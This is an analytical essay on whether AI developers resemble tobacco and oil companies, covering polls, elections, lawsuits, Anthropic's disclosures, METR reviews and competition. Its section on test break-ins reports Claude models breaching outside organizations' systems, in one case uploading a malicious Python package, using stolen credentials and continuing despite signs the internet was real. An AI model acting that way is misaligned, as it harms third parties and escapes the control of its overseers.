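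Alexander had predicted that shame would fall mainly on the companies most capable of feeling it, and the signers did choose Anthropic, the developer best known for caring about safety. They would say this reputation is the problem, because it reassures people who ought to be alarmed. Mowshowitz takes a position between them, arguing that Anthropic may be the best available company and still not be good enough.

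*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Investors seem not to have minded much, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. Nobody knows how much it would have raised otherwise, and the effects may show up in its recruiting before they reach its shareholders.

### Polls, votes and money

The public was already wary of AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest British survey, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with it, up from 62% in 2023. Transformer also cites Ipsos polling that found growing doubt worldwide that AI companies behave ethically. One participant in the argument over stigma cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. People can agree with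 that without distrusting any company, and several heads of AI companies have signed a statement with the same wording.

Two American polls from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether such worries affected votes. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents to a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll on November 3, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026).

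The results differ mostly because the polls asked different questions. The first let voters name any issue, but only one, so it didn't capture concern about AI among those who ranked it second. The second asked about AI directly, and people tend to say that whatever a pollster mentions is important. Even more of the second poll's respondents cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Both polls combined AI with data centers, so the results don't separate voters who fear superintelligence from those with higher electricity bills. Neither poll asked whom voters blamed.

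The clearest results were about data centers. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Newton (2026) recounts in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Gina Hinojosa became governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". A data center is a much easier target than superintelligence because voters can see it. But if a town refuses one, the company may just build it in the next county, and it can go on training the same model.

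Political action committees (PACs) that favored AI regulation also outspent their opponents on the elections, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million in Gage's count. Leading the Future, a PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed AI regulation. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). All 11 candidates whom two of the pro-regulation PACs worked to defeat lost. However, Democrats won both houses of Congress that night, so any PAC that opposed Republicans would have done well whatever it said about AI.

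An attack by the industry was central to one race for Congress. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He told The Up and Up that the act would guard against what tobacco companies did when they knew cigarettes caused cancer and denied it. When he ran for Congress, the industry-backed Leading the Future made him its top target. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports regulation, told Axios that the backlash raised Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

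Bores still lost the primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and wanted to halt data center construction, so the race can't show whether voters preferred a candidate who was tough on AI. It does suggest that the industry made itself a villain by spending so much against one man, so campaigners may not have to construct a culprit when a company acts this way.

The RAISE Act became law in December 2025, before any of these elections. Since November, politicians have proposed much more. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California's new proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and Representative Lori Trahan has added self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks covered by a federal bill. These measures would do more to address the danger advocates describe than a ban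 on one data center, but none has passed.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

Government lawyers have acted on harms that have already happened. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors, four months after Florida brought its own case. They modeled their suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta, which the state won in March.

The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether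 the allegations are true.

These cases fit the law much better than a fear of extinction does. After a suicide, a state can point to a specific death and a grieving family, and it can compare what the chatbot wrote with what the company promised parents. It can't yet point to anyone whom superintelligence has injured. The likely remedies (penalties, warnings and better protection for young users) also fit the alleged harm, but they would do little to slow the race that Coxon and the hunger strikers object to, because a developer could make its chatbot safe for teenagers while training a far more powerful model.

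The suits could still help those campaigners indirectly. If the suits get as far as the Minnesota tobacco case did, OpenAI may have to hand over documents showing how it weighed safety against growth, and some might concern more than the risks to children. AI companies now also face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems, according to *AISN #86*. These are closer to what safety advocates fear, but a plaintiff seeking damages will still have to show an injury that has already happened.

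## How far AI developers resemble tobacco, oil and social media companies

Campaigners who compare AI developers to cigarette makers are right about some features of the industry and wrong about others. The table compares four industries on five features that affect whether blaming companies is accurate and whether it could reduce the harm. The AI column covers the catastrophe that safety advocates fear from the most capable models, not the harm to minors in the states' suits against OpenAI.

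| Feature | Cigarettes | Oil | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment of known danger | Proven in court | Misleading advertisements, but no court finding | A jury found that Meta misled people about child safety | Little evidence so far, and some executives warn of catastrophe |
| How few firms cause the harm | A handful in the US | Many; ExxonMobil's share in 2024 was 1.58% | A handful | A handful, with others months behind |
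| Would others replace a firm that stopped? | Yes, almost at once | Partly | Probably, though users' friends would have to move too | Probably, within months |
| Is the product useful? | Hardly | Essential for now | Yes, for many users | Yes, increasingly |
| Has the harm happened? | Yes, on a huge scale | Yes, and it is growing | For some users; the scale is disputed | Not the catastrophe |

The AI industry looks most like the tobacco industry in how few companies are involved, and least like it on concealment, which was central to the case against the cigarette makers and Exxon.

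### Executives who announce the danger

The accusation "they knew" is damaging when a company has told the public something else. It does much less damage to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Cigarette makers made no similar disclosure in 1960, and their public denials were central to the case Judge Kessler decided.

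Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of candor, though. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, because investors who have read a warning find it harder to sue. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company rarely accused of endangering humanity, used 50,400.

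A warning also does little to excuse exposing people to a risk they can't refuse. Cigarette makers told juries that smokers had read the warning on the pack, a defence that was at least relevant to people who bought cigarettes. People who never use AI would still suffer in an AI catastrophe, so they are more like non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke.

The charge against a developer that warns in public is therefore recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. Anthropic admits that it thinks the danger is serious and that it is building the technology anyway, so campaigners don't need leaked memos to prove either point. They still have to show that its reason is inadequate. Its main reason is that other companies and countries would build powerful AI even if Anthropic didn't, so the argument is mostly about competition.

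A developer whose leaders sincerely think the danger is exaggerated may be negligent, but it isn't reckless in this sense. So campaigners have their clearest evidence of recklessness against the company that talks most openly about the danger.

### Break-ins during tests

An AI company can warn about extinction in general terms and still hide recent incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins is a good test of whether a company will do this, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing them down.

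On July 30, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Claude's instructions were to retrieve secret information from a fictional target without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet connected. OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape from a test environment nine days before Anthropic's announcement.

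At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also wrote in a letter to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI included the letter in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprinted.

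In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Researchers then re-ran the model from points in the middle of the episode, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. It mostly carried on, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue. It admitted that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. (*Misalignment* is behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.)

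Anthropic behaved very differently from the cigarette companies. It corrected its account within weeks and published the most embarrassing transcript, whereas Philip Morris sold light cigarettes as the lower-tar choice for decades after its own research had undercut that claim. However, silence would have been risky for Anthropic, because the victims were other organizations that could have gone public themselves.

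The company's broader assurances did less well under scrutiny. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The models' limited capability will also become less reassuring as they improve.

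Jurkovic and colleagues read a fuller version of the report than the public did, and examples in it made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Of everything in these reviews, this comes closest to the gap between private knowledge and public statements that damaged the cigarette makers. But this gap is much smaller. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it did neither and let the reviewers describe the gap.

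Anthropic used its right to redact in November, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the difference. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

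Some critics don't trust METR either. Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because some METR staff, by METR's own account, have close friends at AI companies and share a research center with some of their employees. The October review was fairly harsh, which is some evidence that these ties haven't compromised METR's evaluators. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, is harder to answer. A judge could force the cigarette companies to hand over their papers, but METR has no such power.

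### A promise to stop

The accusation of broken promises has better support than that of concealment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risks were under control.

Amodei replied to Calvin's list of complaints in October, and Mowshowitz summarizes his defense of the change as a need for flexibility. This defense is weak because the promise to stop was supposed to remove that flexibility. Such a promise is useful only if it binds the company when stopping is expensive. Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business, such as supporting a California safety law when AI regulation was unpopular and blocking uses of its models that might help someone make a biological weapon. These are evidence that the company sometimes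 accepts losing money for safety, but not that it would drop out of the AI race.

A close parallel is the "Frank Statement" of 1954, in which the cigarette companies promised to put people's health above every other business consideration and to cooperate with public health officials. They then spent decades doing the opposite while claiming to keep their word. Anthropic changed its promise in a published document, which is more honest, but people who had joined or defended the company because of the promise have reason to feel misled.

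Amodei still says, in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. That leaves the judgment to the company, with no test that an outsider could apply.

### Who pays for the research

Scholars compared technology companies with tobacco companies before most people had heard of Anthropic. The fullest comparison, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), concerns corporate funding of universities. Cigarette makers set up a council that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on academic science. Much of the science was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The industry's lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused to fund proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous.

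To see how far technology companies had similar influence, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined "Big Tech" as 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money from at least one of these companies. When they also counted past jobs, internships and student funding, the figure rose to 32.

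These figures show that company money is widespread, but not that companies use it to tame their critics. In the same data, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received company money, which is also 58%, so the companies don't seem to have singled out people who study ethics. The broader count is so inclusive that it would cover Mohamed Abdalla, who had been an intern at Google and still wrote the paper.

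Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the companies' funding can shape which questions researchers ask, even if nobody means it to. They don't claim that the companies intend to distort research, because no lawsuit has produced documents that would prove it. The best evidence they cite is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone".

Academics who read early drafts objected that peer review already protects research from bias. Abdalla and Abdalla answered that medicine had peer review too, and nobody in public health thought it made tobacco money safe. This is a good answer because peer review can catch errors in a paper but can't make up for studies that were never funded. Abdalla and Abdalla concede other differences: most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, the damage from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than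 a death, and researchers often can't study these systems unless the companies give them access.

The paper also explains why it uses tobacco as the comparison. Readers were defensive until they saw the comparison, so the paper uses it to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. This is an unusually frank example of villain construction in an academic paper. The comparison made readers more critical, but that doesn't show it is accurate.

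The comparison with tobacco fits AI safety research less well. The tobacco council wouldn't pay for work that called smoking dangerous, whereas AI developers employ people to show how their models could be dangerous and publish some of the results. Their funding is still likely to influence research in subtler ways. A researcher paid by a developer may look for ways to make the next model safer and spend less time on whether anyone should build it.

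### Useful products and harms yet to come

AI is useful, which makes it more like oil than tobacco. Amodei expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, though he has a large financial interest in people believing this. More modest benefits already exist. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a mobile signal.

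The model that does this is small enough to run on the phone, so the farmers don't need anyone to win a race to superintelligence. Campaigners can therefore oppose the race without opposing most of what people now do with AI, which is easier than opposing oil production without opposing driving. But slowing the most advanced models could delay medical research, which was never a risk of restricting cigarettes. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and such a delay would put other families in that position.

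The harm is also harder to establish than the lung cancers doctors could count, because the feared catastrophe hasn't happened. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is a judgment, and well-informed people give figures far above and below it. The developers could still be reckless, just as a driver who speeds past a school at lunchtime is reckless even if he hits nobody. Most people can see the danger in that kind of driving, but they can't see it in training a model.

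The tobacco strategy is also slow. The Master Settlement Agreement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report on lung cancer. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years don't have that long to gather documents and win lawsuits. Lawsuits would also be impossible after human extinction, which is the worst outcome they fear.

### What competition excuses

Developers have a serious answer to the charge of recklessness. If one stopped, its rivals would hire its engineers, win its customers and soon reach the same abilities. By continuing, a careful developer can at least influence how the others behave. But every developer can reason this way, so they all continue, even if they would all prefer everyone to slow down. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026) agreed with him about that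 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but otherwise attacked his proposals.

The most obvious replacements for a leading developer are the other leading developers. Behind them are companies that release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run and no company can recall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the score of the best open one. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

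The three-month figure changes with the date and the test. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months in September, using the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. The private tests may be the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident. The leading developers also have unreleased models, so the true gap is probably wider. But all these estimates are in months, which is a short time to solve a hard safety problem.

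They measure how fast the followers move while the leaders are racing ahead. Without the leaders, the followers might be slower, because they would have fewer results to learn from and less reason to hurry. Anthropic evidently believes this to some extent, since it redacted METR's evidence to avoid speeding up its rivals, and Amodei concedes that being in front "also accelerates the field". Calvin's list includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down, but they are also a large part of what makes the race fast.

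The leading developers can also influence the law. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, limit how far AI may take over its own improvement, and pace the development of the most capable models. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favorably to the September essay. A developer that helps pass a law binding all of them can defend itself much better against the charge of recklessness, because such a law would weaken the competitive reason to continue. Campaigners could accuse a developer that lobbies against the law of blocking a solution, as they accuse oil companies of doing.

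An agreement among the developers to slow down could break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The cigarette companies' meeting at the Plaza Hotel is notorious because competitors made a plan together in secret, whereas AI safety advocates want competitors to plan in public with a regulator present. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when Amodei, who is proposing the limits, runs the company that is winning. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's lead, which is a good reason for legislators to write the limits themselves rather than have none.

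### If a campaign made one developer stop

Suppose there are four leading developers, and each has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next five years. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%. A campaign then persuades one developer to stop. The table shows how the total risk depends on what the other three do. All the numbers are invented.

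| What happens | Each developer's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | Four at 3% | 11.5% |
| One stops, and the others don't change | Three at 3% | 8.7% |
| One stops, and the others speed up | Three at 4% | 11.5% |
| One stops, and the others slow down | Three at 2% | 5.9% |
| A rule makes all four more careful | Four at 1% | 3.9% |
| The rule misses one developer | Three at 1%, one at 3% | 5.9% |

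If the campaign stops one company and the others don't change, it removes about a quarter of the risk. But the others will probably hire that company's engineers and win its customers, and may take more risks as a result. If the risk from each of them rises from 3% to 4%, that cancels the whole benefit.

This is worse than the equivalent result for oil. When other producers replace part of ExxonMobil's output, the world still burns slightly less oil. With AI, a single careless developer could cause the catastrophe, so the total risk can rise if the most careful developer stops. If that developer had contributed only 1%, the total would have been 9.6% before the campaign, and the same response from its rivals would raise it to 11.5%. A campaign that targets the company most sensitive to shame could have this effect.

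Stopping one developer might also delay AI development somewhat. If the leader stops and the next company is three months behind, the delay is at most three months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger, but one company's departure is unlikely to provide that much time.

A campaign that gets one AI developer to halt a product has a much better result if the others slow down too. They might do so because they no longer fear losing to the company that stopped, or because they expect the campaign to target them next. There is some precedent for practices spreading among developers. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and later that month the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies recommended similar steps across the industry. But letting in a few evaluators is a much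 smaller concession than halting a product, so this is weak evidence about whether rivals would follow a company that stopped.

A rule for all developers gives the lowest total risk in the table, even though none of them stops, because it lowers the risk from the least careful one. This result depends on whether the rule works and whom it covers. If one developer is not covered, perhaps because it is in another country, it alone accounts for about half of the remaining risk. A campaign could still begin with a single company by demanding that it support a rule binding itself and its rivals, rather than that it close.
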